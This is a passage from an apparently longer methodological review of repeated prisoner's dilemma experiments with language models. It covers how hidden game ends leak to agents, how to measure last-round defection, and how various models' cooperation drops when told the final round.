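A printed round number shows how many rounds have passed, but an agent can work out how many remain only if it also knows or guesses the total. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, printed the current period in every prompt but told the models that the number of periods was unknown. In each period, the agents chose whether to attack. Any attack ended the game; otherwise, the program stopped it after ten periods.

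In the version with three agents, Anthropic's model Sonnet called period ten a "natural focal point" for end-game defection. Of the 80 games, 59 ended with an attack in the first period and four in periods three to nine. Two of the remaining 17 (12%) ended with an attack in period ten, compared with roughly 3% per period from periods two to nine. That is what one would expect if some agents guessed the length from the period number, but two attacks are too few to establish it. In the version with two agents, none of the 28 games that reached period ten ended in an attack.

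Removing the round number often doesn't hide how many rounds have passed. The prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* lists every past round, so a model could count the entries even if they had no labels. A running score can also reveal the count. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a total of 27 points after steady mutual cooperation means nine rounds have passed. The rock-paper-scissors prompts in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* contain both the trial number and the running totals.

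An agent's own notes may also show how many rounds have passed. Chupilkin gave each model its earlier reasoning back, labelled by period. An experimenter can try to hide the count by showing only the last few rounds, but this also removes evidence about the partner. An agent can't play grim trigger for long if the partner's defection drops out of view after three rounds.

Experimenters tend to choose round numbers, and language models may have learned this from the literature. Chupilkin's games lasted 10 periods, and those in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* lasted 50 rounds when the length was fixed. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt mentions only "many rounds", but the game lasts 100. An agent that suspects it is in an experiment has good reason to pay more attention to rounds like these. An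 unusual length such as 37 is harder to guess, at least until the experimenter has used it several times.

The state of the game can also reveal how much time is left. A seller can judge how much of a sales period remains from its unsold stock, and one study of pricing agents tests this directly. In Hidden Agenda, the crew wins once it has deposited 32 gems, so every deposit brings the end closer. In most of the "in the Matrix" games in the first version of Melting Pot, a player that lost an interaction stayed out for 200 steps. This typically divided the 1,000-step episode into four waves of play, so a learner might only need to count to four to recognise the last wave.

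Learners may also keep time without such help. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues point out that both animals and artificial agents can use timing to choose actions. Removing the step counter from a learner's input therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner loses track of time.

Small inconsistencies in wording can reveal the last round. If every prompt except the last includes "You will then see your partner's choice," a model may detect the omission. A phrase such as "one more decision" is a more obvious signal. The safest approach is to build every round's prompt from the same template and to wait until after the agent's last move to tell it that the game is over.

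### When every earlier game lasted ten rounds

Training can reveal when a game will end, even if nothing in the current game does. Suppose an agent has played only ten-round episodes and now enters a game of unstated length. Before the first round, it gives probability *p* to another ten-round game and 1 − *p* to a game with a 0.1 chance of ending after each round.

A ten-round game is certain to reach round ten. A game with the random end gets that far with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. By Bayes' rule, once round ten arrives, the agent should believe that this is a ten-round game with probability

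*p* / (*p* + 0.39(1 − *p*)).

In that case, round ten is certainly the last, and otherwise it is the last with probability 0.1. Combining the two cases gives the stopping probabilities below.

| Initial belief in a ten-round game (*p*) | Stopping chance in round 9 | Stopping chance in round 10 | Stopping chance in round 11, if reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
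| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

An agent that starts undecided, with *p* at 0.5, assigns a very low chance to round nine being the last and a better-than-even chance to round ten. Whether it should defect in round ten depends on its partner. The one-half threshold from the 7-to-15-round game doesn't apply, because the chance of stopping falls again after round ten.

Against grim trigger, defecting in round ten is worthwhile only if the stopping chance is above 0.9, which requires an initial belief *p* above about 0.76. Against the milder tit-for-tat, the stopping chance only has to exceed one third, which requires *p* above about 0.12.

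If an agent has only seen games of ten rounds, its *p* should be close to 1. A reinforcement learner that can count to ten reaches the same position without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. Such agents can learn that the game ends at round ten even if no one announces it.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats a language model's predictions as approximately Bayesian updates on the history in its prompt. This idealisation requires that the model never give zero probability to something that can happen. An agent certain that every game lasts ten rounds violates this condition. If round eleven arrives, Bayes' rule doesn't define what the agent should believe, and its behaviour depends on how its training generalises.

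Repeating a test can create the same problem. If an agent starts out believing there is a 1% chance that all games last ten rounds, and otherwise expects the random end, that probability should rise to 21% after one ten-round game and 87% after two. An agent that remembers its earlier games will soon learn a fixed hidden length, so the experimenter needs to vary the length between games or have the agent start each one with no memory of the others.

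### Checking for leaks

An experimenter can test whether agents recognise a hidden end by running some games well past the usual stopping point. If games normally stop after round ten, a batch might run to round twenty-five with the same prompt. For each round, the experimenter takes the games in which the agent has cooperated so far and calculates the share in which it now defects. A sharp rise in this share in round ten that disappears in round eleven suggests that agents took ten to be the end. A gradual rise over many rounds looks more like the end-timing that Duffy and colleagues found in people. Chupilkin's two attacks in period ten fit either pattern, because none of the games had a period eleven.

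It's best to choose the suspicious rounds in advance, such as 10, 20, any length used in training and any minimum stated in the prompt, because if an experimenter tests all twenty-five rounds at the usual 5% significance level, at least one is likely to look unusual by chance. The batch of games also has to be large enough to distinguish a leak from chance. If 3% of games that are still cooperative normally see their first defection in any given round, then 100 games that reach round ten without a defection should produce about three in that round, so fifteen would be strong evidence of a leak.

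When game lengths vary at random, the experimenter can also compare games that ended in a given round with games that continued past it. Agents move before the game ends, so in round seven, for example, both groups should cooperate equally often, apart from chance. If agents defect more in the games that are about to stop, something in the program is probably revealing the end.

An experimenter can ask a language model directly how likely it is that the current round is the last. To keep the question from affecting play, the experimenter asks it in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. Useful times to ask are the first round and the rounds just before, at and after one where the model might expect the game to end. If the prompt gives a constant stopping chance of 0.1, the answer should be 0.1 every time. If the prompt contains no information about length, a jump in the answer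 at round ten would suggest that the model expects games to last ten rounds.

Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, asked agents how likely they think the game is to end. The closest evidence comes from remarks that models make while explaining their moves, such as Gemini's mistaken estimate of four rounds. Chupilkin warns against reading such explanations as direct reports of hidden mental states, and the same caution applies to a stated probability. A jump in that probability is much more convincing if defection rises in the same round.

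Many reinforcement learners compute a value estimate, which is a prediction of the reward still to come. Researchers can examine this estimate even though they can't question the learner. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents that compute it from the same memory they use to choose actions. If the average estimate falls as a hidden end approaches, while opportunities to earn reward stay the same, the learner is probably tracking time. With a discount rate of 0.99, most of this fall would appear in the last few hundred steps, so an average over the whole episode could easily miss it.

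## Measuring last-round defection and the effect of hiding the end

To judge whether hiding the end works, an experimenter needs to measure how much agents defect in the last round and how much hiding the end changes that. Both measurements are easy to get wrong because agents can reach the same cooperation rate in round ten in very different ways.

### Four ways to score a game

Last-round cooperation is the share of agents that cooperate in the final round. The endgame drop is the cooperation rate in early rounds minus that share. Experimenters also record the round in which an agent first defects. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behaviour in language models, gives an agent that never defects a value one higher than the number of rounds, which is 11 in a ten-round game. Experimenters can also count the points that a partner who is still cooperating loses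 when the agent defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner loses 3 points by getting 0 instead of 3.

The table scores five agents that each play ten rounds against tit-for-tat. "Early" here means rounds one to five.

| Agent's play | Cooperation in round ten | Endgame drop (points) | First defection | Partner's loss in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 100% | 0 | 11 | 0 |
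| Defects in round ten only | 0% | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Defects from round eight on | 0% | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Defects in rounds two and ten | 0% | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| Defects throughout | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Last-round cooperation is the same for four of these agents. A drop of zero is consistent with steady cooperation, steady defection, or unravelling that has already reached round one. Within a single game, such unravelling looks exactly like steady defection, so only the agents' earlier games can show whether they used to cooperate.

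The measured effect also depends on which earlier rounds are compared with the last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines an "endgame effect" as cooperation in round ten minus cooperation in round nine. An agent that defects from round eight on scores zero on this measure. The paper also sorts models into three types: those that cooperate more than 50% of the time in round ten, those that fall from above 50% in round nine to below 10% in round ten, and those that stay below 20% throughout. A model that cooperates until round seven and then stops fits none of these types. Some models played only seven games each, so for them "below 10%" meant no cooperation in any game. A model with a true last-round cooperation rate of 30% would produce that result 8% of the time.

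The round of first defection is a good measure of unravelling if agents cooperate up to some round and then defect for good. Jung and colleagues warn that groups of language models don't always play this way. Some defect on and off, or at random early in the game. If an agent always defects in round ten and also defects by accident in 5% of earlier rounds, its first defection comes on average in round 8.0, as if cooperation had unravelled by two rounds. Averaging over agents can also mislead. If half never defect, which counts as round 11, and half defect from the start, the average is round six, even though no agent switched from cooperating to defecting.

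The partner's loss comes closest to measuring harm, but it depends on the partner as much as on the agent. If two agents both defect in round ten, neither exploits the other, though either would have exploited a cooperator. An agent that defects from round eight on does its damage in round eight, so measuring the loss only in round ten misses it.

Agents can also stop cooperating in the last round for reasons unrelated to the end. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes an example from the collective-risk dilemma, in which players pay into a common pool and risk losing what they kept if the pool misses a target. Two models often paid nothing in round ten. Qwen3-235B seemed to do so because it was the last round, whatever the state of the pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did so when the pool had already reached the target and further payments had no use. The experimenters could separate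 the two cases because they split the last moves by the state of the pool and compared them with moves in rounds seven to nine when the target had already been met at the start of the round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding mistake is to count retaliation as exploitation. If the partner defected in round nine, an agent playing tit-for-tat defects in round ten whether or not the game is about to end. One remedy is to measure the share of agents that defect in round ten only in games where both players cooperated through round nine. This excludes games in which unravelling began earlier, which tend to be more common when the end is known, so the share is best reported next to the endgame drop.

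### The difference in drops

The effect of hiding the end is the endgame drop in cooperation when agents know the end minus the drop when the end is hidden. In an invented example, cooperation falls from 90% in early rounds to 40% in round ten when agents know that round ten is the last. When the end is hidden, it falls from 90% to 85%. The drops are 50 and 5 percentage points, so the effect of hiding the end is 45 percentage points.

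Suppose each arm of the experiment (the known end and the hidden end) has 100 independent games, with one agent scored per game. The standard error of the difference in last-round cooperation is

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.061.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 12 points, so the data are compatible with a true last-round difference of 33 to 57 points. The margin for the difference in drops also depends on the early rounds. The simplest way to get it is to calculate the drop for each game and use the spread of those drops.

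*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) used 30 runs per condition. With 30 games per arm, the last-round margin would be 22 points, still small enough to detect a 45-point effect easily. Smaller effects need far more data. If the true last-round rates were 75% and 85%, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 480 games per arm.

Subtracting the early rounds helps avoid attributing to the ending rule a difference that was there from the start, but it can also hide information. Here are three hypothetical results.

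| | Known end, early → last | Hidden end, early → last | Difference in last round | Difference in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding protects the last round | 90% → 40% | 90% → 85% | 45 | 45 |
| Hiding also lowers cooperation throughout | 90% → 40% | 60% → 55% | 15 | 45 |
| The known end has already unravelled | 10% → 10% | 90% → 85% | 75 | −5 |

In the middle row, hiding the end removes most of the drop, but the agents also cooperate much less in the early rounds, so the pair may well end up worse off. In the bottom row, the difference in drops is slightly negative even though hiding the end restores nearly all the lost cooperation. I would distrust any result reported as a difference in drops without the four rates used to calculate it.

 

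The comparison also has to use the same round in both arms. If the known-end game lasts ten rounds and the hidden-end game lasts fifteen, the comparison uses round ten from each. When the end is random, only some games reach round ten. With a 0.1 chance of stopping after each round, 39% do, so matching 100 known-end games takes about 260 random-end games.

### Keeping everything else the same

Ideally, the games in both arms have the same true length and the prompts differ in one sentence. Pal and colleagues came close by specifying "exactly ten" rounds in one prompt and "at least ten" in the other, and playing ten rounds in both cases. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) equalised length differently in *Coopshift*, a study of how training changes cooperation. They told models that another round would follow with probability 99%, but recorded exactly 200 rounds every time. This makes the prompt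 inaccurate, since a game that continued with that probability would reach round 200 only 14% of the time.

An extra arm can help rule out other explanations. The experimenter truthfully announces twenty rounds and measures cooperation in round ten, when the agent has been told a definite length but is not in the last round. A fall in cooperation there would have to come from something other than the end of the game.

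Even with matched prompts, the two arms develop different histories as play goes on, because a defection in round four affects later rounds. To prevent this, an experimenter can write the history in advance, for instance nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and ask only for the next move. Liu and colleagues gave models identical records of past play and varied whether the instructions described a final round or possible future interaction. The models' choices depended on which version they read. But models in the future-interaction version were also told that their actions would be visible and given a long-run goal, so the ending may not account for the whole difference. A scripted history can also put agents in a situation they wouldn't have reached, because some would never have cooperated for nine rounds.

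The known-end and hidden-end arms should also show the same amount of history. Liu and colleagues found that models cooperated less when they could see the last forty rounds than when they could see the last two. The fall averaged about 8 percentage points in models trained on demonstrations and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. An experimenter who shortens the history only in the hidden-end arm, to conceal the round count, could mistake a resulting rise in cooperation for an effect of hiding the end.

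The meaning of an endgame drop in cooperation depends on the partner. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* has models play a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against four fixed policies: tit-for-tat, random moves, constant cooperation and constant defection. Only tit-for-tat responds to what the agent does. Against the other three, a perfect point-maximiser would defect from round one and so show no endgame drop. Tit-for-tat or grim trigger is therefore the right fixed partner for this measurement.

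In self-play, where copies of one model play each other, a change to the prompt affects the agent, its partner and the history they produce together. In a ten-round game, an agent may defect in round nine because it expects its copy to defect in round ten. Self-play includes this effect of a known end, so it is useful for predicting what happens when such agents meet. Using a fixed partner shows more clearly how the agent itself responds to the last round.

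Option labels can also influence the result. Jung and colleagues called the moves C and D, the letters used in the published literature. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) uses J for cooperation and F for defection in some prompts. Even with neutral letters, a model can favor one letter or whichever option the prompt lists first. Swapping the letters and the order in half the games of each arm largely averages out these preferences.

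A comprehension check catches agents that have misread the game. The agent is asked, in a copy of the conversation that is later discarded, what it would earn by defecting on a cooperator and, in the known arm, whether another round follows round ten. An agent that expects an eleventh round hasn't faced a known end. Researchers should report results for all agents alongside results for those that passed, because if more agents fail in one arm, removing them makes the arms differ in more than the ending rule.

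The margin of 12 points assumed 100 independent games, but games played by a language model can easily be correlated. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time it reads the same prompt, 100 games against tit-for-tat provide little more information than one. Suppose the experimenter instead writes ten versions of the prompt and runs ten games with each, and last moves under the same version have a correlation of 0.9. The 100 games then provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or 11, independent games, and the margin grows from 12 points to 36. Adding versions of the prompt narrows the margin far more than running more games with the same versions. In self-play, the two last moves of a game also count as one observation, because each player has been reacting to the other.

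For a claim about language models in general, the number of models matters more than the number of games. Liu and colleagues calculate one estimate for each of their seven model families and then average them, so a family with many games can't dominate the result.

### An experiment with a misdescribed ending

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven language models play several games in pairs, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages before each round. They later corrected the paper and retitled it *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

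The first version compared the models' play with the equilibrium for a hidden length of 7 to 15 rounds, which is to defect in every round. The models' recorded cooperation rate settled at about 70%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted this as a departure from equilibrium and argued that such cooperation requires a player to model its partner's willingness to cooperate.

But every game ran for 15 rounds, and the models knew of no upper bound, so the corrected version drops that benchmark. High cooperation in this game no longer counts as a departure from rational play, and it doesn't confirm any particular theory.

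The correction also revealed that the program had wrongly recorded a defection whenever a model returned an empty answer. The table gives cooperation rates with and without those entries.

| Rounds | As recorded | Empty answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.897 | 0.945 |
| 3–4 | 0.859 | 0.954 |
| 5–6 | 0.820 | 0.938 |
| 7–8 | 0.795 | 0.930 |
| 9–10 | 0.761 | 0.894 |
| 11–15 | 0.760 | 0.895 |

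Empty answers rose from 5% of moves in the first two rounds to 15% in the last five, which looked like a gradual loss of cooperation. The recorded cooperation rate fell by 14 points from the first block to the last, but by 5 points when empty answers were excluded.

The model Kimi K2 was the worst affected. 78% of its answers were empty because it had used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning before giving a move. These were recorded as defections, so its cooperation seemed to fall from 77% to 5%. The first version called it the only model that played this game strategically, a claim Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew. Removing the empty answers may not repair the data completely, since partners presumably saw the recorded defections and may have retaliated.

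Models that gave an answer mostly cooperated throughout the fifteen rounds, at corrected rates of 0.89 to 0.95, when the prompt contained no sign of an end. These rates can't show whether hiding the end was the reason, because no group of models was told that round fifteen was the last.

Cooperation could also have fallen in the last round without this being visible in the average for rounds eleven to fifteen. If it was 95% in rounds eleven to fourteen, it could have been as low as 68% in round fifteen with the same average. To measure the effect of hiding the end, the experiment would need a known-end arm of the same length and a separate cooperation rate for round fifteen in both arms.

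## Language models told the number of rounds

Hiding the end of a game can only prevent last-round defection that would otherwise happen, so an experimenter needs to know how often language models defect when told in the prompt which round is last. This rate varies greatly between models. In ten-round games, some cooperate for nine rounds and almost always defect in the tenth, while others play the last round much like the one before it.

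### GPT-4 and the last round

Elif Akata and colleagues ran an early test in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023 and published in a longer version in 2025. They told each model in the prompt that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and gave it the number of the current round. They tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

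Each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave each 5, and defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 10. GPT-4 scored 80 points against a scripted partner that always cooperated, so it must have cooperated in all ten rounds. It would have scored 82 by defecting only in the last round. Claude 2 scored 98 against the same partner by defecting in nine of the ten rounds.

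However, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even when the partner cooperated in every remaining round. In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round. Evidently, GPT-4 will exploit a partner when the prompt implies that the partner won't retaliate. Its cooperation in round ten therefore looks more like a failure to infer that the partner can't retaliate after the last round than a refusal to exploit the partner.

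In further tests, GPT-4 again did not change its behaviour in the last round. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may lack mechanisms for backward induction because its training on predicting the next word makes it focus on the immediate context. But a model can defect in the last round without backward induction, as it only has to recognise that its partner can't reply. Next-word training also can't be the whole explanation, since later models start with the same kind of training and some of them do defect.

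### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

Felipe Affonso ran a much larger test in April 2026. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, he had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. To study the last round, he used ten-round games in which players can cooperate, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the current round and the total, as in "round 1 of 10", and labeled the moves with neutral letters.

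The nine "frontier" models, the developers' more advanced ones, played only against scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a constant defector. They played each opponent once in each type of game. The other sixteen models also played each other. The table gives cooperation rates for eight models.

| Model (developer) | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
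| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

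Affonso describes three patterns. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of their last rounds. In 61 games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 33 times in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, hardly cooperated at all.

Three models in the table fit none of these patterns as he defines them. GPT-4.1 misses the second pattern only because its cooperation rate in round nine was just under the required 50%. It went from cooperating in 32 games to cooperating in one, which is practically the same as what Gemini 3 Pro did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely, but from a lower level. Sonnet 4.5 went from cooperating in 53 games to 28. So the sudden drop is not limited to Google's models, and at least one of Anthropic's frontier models shows a milder version of it.

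The figure of seven games per model mentioned earlier comes from a note in the paper's supplement that conflicts with the supplement's tables. The tables must be right, because 56.9% is 41 games out of 72 and can't be a result from seven games. If the games are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's true rate of last-round cooperation is unlikely to be above 6%, while Opus 4.6's could be anywhere from about 45% to 68%. The gap between them is far too large to be chance. For comparison, Dal Bó's students cooperated in about 11% of last rounds when they knew which round was the last.

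### Retaliation in the last round

Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Its defections in the other 43% were not necessarily exploitation, because several of the scripted opponents defect a lot and the model usually defects in return.

Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If these rates also held in round ten, the model would cooperate 57% of the time in that round when about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Most of its round-ten defections would then be retaliation. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100% of the time in the standard prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, so they did not defect in round ten of those games. But this result covers only one game per model, and Sonnet 4.5 must have defected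 late against some of its other opponents.

The published curves don't show last-round defection separately for games where both players had cooperated through round nine. This matters less for Gemini 3 Pro, which never cooperated in the last round, in any game or against any opponent.

Pooling different games causes another problem. In the harshest of the four dilemmas, exploiting a cooperator earns 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. In a game about sharing a resource, everyone gets nothing if the players together take too much. Even a selfish player may have reason to hold back in the last round of that game, so zero cooperation isn't the right benchmark for every game in the curves.

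### "Terminal value" and "strategic" cooperation

Affonso suggests that the Anthropic models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something to pursue for its own sake. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro plays strategically, building trust and then exploiting it in the last round, consistent with the reputation argument of Kreps and colleagues.

There is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro responds to the last round, but it seems to reason only one step, recognising that nothing follows round ten. Full backward induction would have it defect from the start, and even one more step would lower cooperation in round nine, but its cooperation rate was 54.1% in both round eight and round nine. Its moves don't establish whether it cooperated earlier in order to exploit its partner later, because a model that reciprocates until it sees that the current round is the last would make the same moves without planning.

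The models also wrote down their reasoning in each round, and Affonso counted the words. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned "trust" and "reputation" through round nine, then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. This adds little to what the moves show, since a model that is about to defect will naturally write about defecting. Each model's overall word counts are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 used the word "trust" at nearly the same rate (3.8 and 3.9 times per 1,000 words) but behaved very differently in the last round. An observer would therefore learn little about an agent's final move from how much it talks about trust in the early rounds.

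The word "fairness" distinguishes the models better. Gemini 3 Pro uses it 1.4 times per 1,000 words, and Opus 4.6 uses it 4.7 times. According to Affonso, the Anthropic models that keep cooperating refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. This fits his interpretation, but he acknowledges that the design can't rule out another explanation, that these models simply aren't inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

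The design can't distinguish a model that values cooperation from one that never considers what is special about round ten, because both make the same move. Opus 4.6 also plays much like tit-for-tat, so a third possibility is that it picked up that strategy from the literature and follows it to the end without valuing cooperation or considering that the game is about to end.

The experimenter's instructions also matter, because a model that cooperates in round ten hasn't failed at its task if it wasn't told to maximise its points. Affonso describes a prompt with the rules, the history and a request for a move. He planned versions that gave the model a goal, but didn't run them at scale.

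To narrow down why a model cooperates in round ten, an experimenter could ask it which move earns more in that round. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, misunderstanding the incentive doesn't explain its choice. The experimenter could then repeat the game with an instruction to maximise points and see whether the model still cooperates.

Affonso's games also include the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or passing. Under backward induction, a player should end it at the first opportunity. A model that did so but still cooperated in round ten of the dilemma would clearly be able to reason backwards. Affonso combines the centipede results with results from other games in a single score for strategic depth, so making this comparison would require the underlying data.

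### How much there is to suppress

Every model in this study was told the number of rounds, so the results show how much cooperation falls in the last round but not whether hiding the end would prevent the fall. If hiding the end made Gemini 3 Pro play round ten like round nine, its cooperation in round ten would rise by about 54 points. Sonnet 4.6's cooperation did not drop between rounds nine and ten, so hiding the end has no such drop to prevent.

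GPT-5 Nano is harder to judge. Affonso concludes that it treats each round as a separate decision to defect, but a player that had carried backward induction to round one would also defect throughout. The two should behave differently if the end is hidden and has no known upper bound, because the player using backward induction would have no known last round to reason from and might begin to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano mentions "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus 4.6, but that fits either explanation.

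### Whether models learn to defect earlier

People who play many ten-round games tend to start defecting earlier as they gain experience, as Selten and Stoecker found with their students. In May 2026, Jung and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They used five small models that anyone can download, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three were "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: Qwen3-8B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, were ordinary instruction-following models.

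In each test, five copies of one model formed a society, and every pair played a ten-round match. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score. The pairs then played again, with records of all earlier matches added to the prompt. The agents could not tell who their partner was, but they could learn from the records even though the models themselves did not change.

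As people play more sets of matches, they switch to defection earlier. Jung and colleagues found no clean pattern of this kind in the models, because of the on-and-off and random defections described earlier.

The reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote in a separate 30-round test suggests one cause. In round three, it assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability *p*. Cooperating would then earn 3*p* points on average, and defecting would earn 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The second number is always larger, so it chose to defect. This calculation is right for the last round, but in round three it leaves out the effect of defecting on the 27 rounds still to come. An agent that reasons like this in every round would already be defecting before the last one, so telling it the game's length should make little difference.

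Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total score. Qwen3-8B cooperated more and first defected later, while Llama changed little. In the 30-round test, some partners played generously and others tried to extort points. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with the two kinds grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. A model that takes later rounds into account has more reason to cooperate early. It may also show a larger drop in cooperation near the end, because it was cooperating more before then.

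Some of the societies included copies of the same model that were instructed to keep cooperating. These were called "resilient cooperators", after the human players whom Mao and colleagues had identified. When two of the five agents had these instructions, the other three first defected an average of 0.6 rounds later in the reasoning models and 1.4 rounds earlier in the instruction-following ones. The second average reflects a change only in Gemma, whose agents defected 2.9 rounds earlier, while Llama's timing did not change. The resilient cooperators were told not to exploit the final rounds, so their own behaviour in the last round is not evidence of a natural disposition to cooperate.

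### Tests from the summer and autumn of 2026

Later studies add some evidence, though less about the last round itself. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models with results from human experiments. The models were chosen to be small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, unlike the frontier systems in Affonso's test. The games included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a ten-round public goods game for four players.

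Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round of the public goods game, but none matched people's contributions by the end. In the dilemma, no model's average cooperation fell within the human range. A mismatch could mean that a model cooperated more or less than people late in the game, so it doesn't establish how often these models defect in the last round. Bin Tareaf also found that swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two moves lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's drop in round ten.

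*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families broke their commitments in each of ten rounds. In the public goods game, the GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round, 1% in the ninth and 5% in the tenth. Across fourteen combinations of model and game, the rate never rose by more than 4 percentage points from the ninth round to the tenth, and in most it fell.

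This is some evidence against a general rise in betrayal at the end, provided the agents knew that the tenth round was the last. But an agent can defect without breaking a promise, for example by announcing in the last round that it will contribute nothing and then contributing nothing.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studied four models that could send each other messages in words or numbers, and repeated each ten-round game 20 times. Its main comparison uses only cooperation in the final round, which is enough to compare types of message but not to show whether cooperation fell toward the end of the game.

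### Does last-round defection rise with capability?

To cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, a model has to sustain cooperation and also recognise the end. GPT-4 could sustain cooperation but seems not to have recognised the end. Its successor GPT-4.1 did both, and Pal and colleagues found last-round defection in GPT-5 as well. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at most 18.5% of games in any round, so it had little cooperation to abandon. The later Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperate for much of the game, but their cooperation drops sharply in the last round. On this evidence, more capable models are better at exploiting a known end.

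Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern. Cooperation fell by 29 points between rounds nine and ten for Sonnet 4.5, but did not fall for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. It also barely changed in the last round for the two Opus models, which are probably no less able than GPT-4.1 to notice that round ten of ten is the last. Affonso finds that a model's developer is a better predictor of its overall cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it is a reasoning model.

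He also compared three pairs of models, each with one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions scored higher on strategic depth in all three pairs, but their overall cooperation was much the same in two and somewhat higher in the third:

| Pair | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
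| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

These are averages over all rounds, so extended reasoning could still have changed play in the last one.

Affonso suggests that more capable models may cooperate more, since Anthropic's larger models cooperate about 70% of the time and the small Haiku 4.5 about 40%. But the two groups had different opponents. Haiku also played against other language models, many of which defect, and its opponents cooperated in 50% of the moves it could respond to, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. Based on its own response rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time in those rounds instead of 37% if it had seen as much cooperation as Opus 4.6 did, which would close nearly half the gap. The models may have caused some of the difference in their opponents' behaviour, because a partner that cooperates more gets more cooperation back.

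Overall cooperation is a poor guide to cooperation in the last round. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models from 2025 and 2026 in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperated in 59% and 0% of last rounds respectively in Affonso's test.

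The most plausible reading is that a model needs a certain level of capability to time a last-round defection, and that its training determines whether it uses that ability. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few model families at particular moments, and because developers change capability and training together with each release. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ enough that experimenters can't assume a new version will behave like the last one. They should measure how much its cooperation drops near a known end before testing whether hiding the end helps.

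## Language models with a hidden or random end

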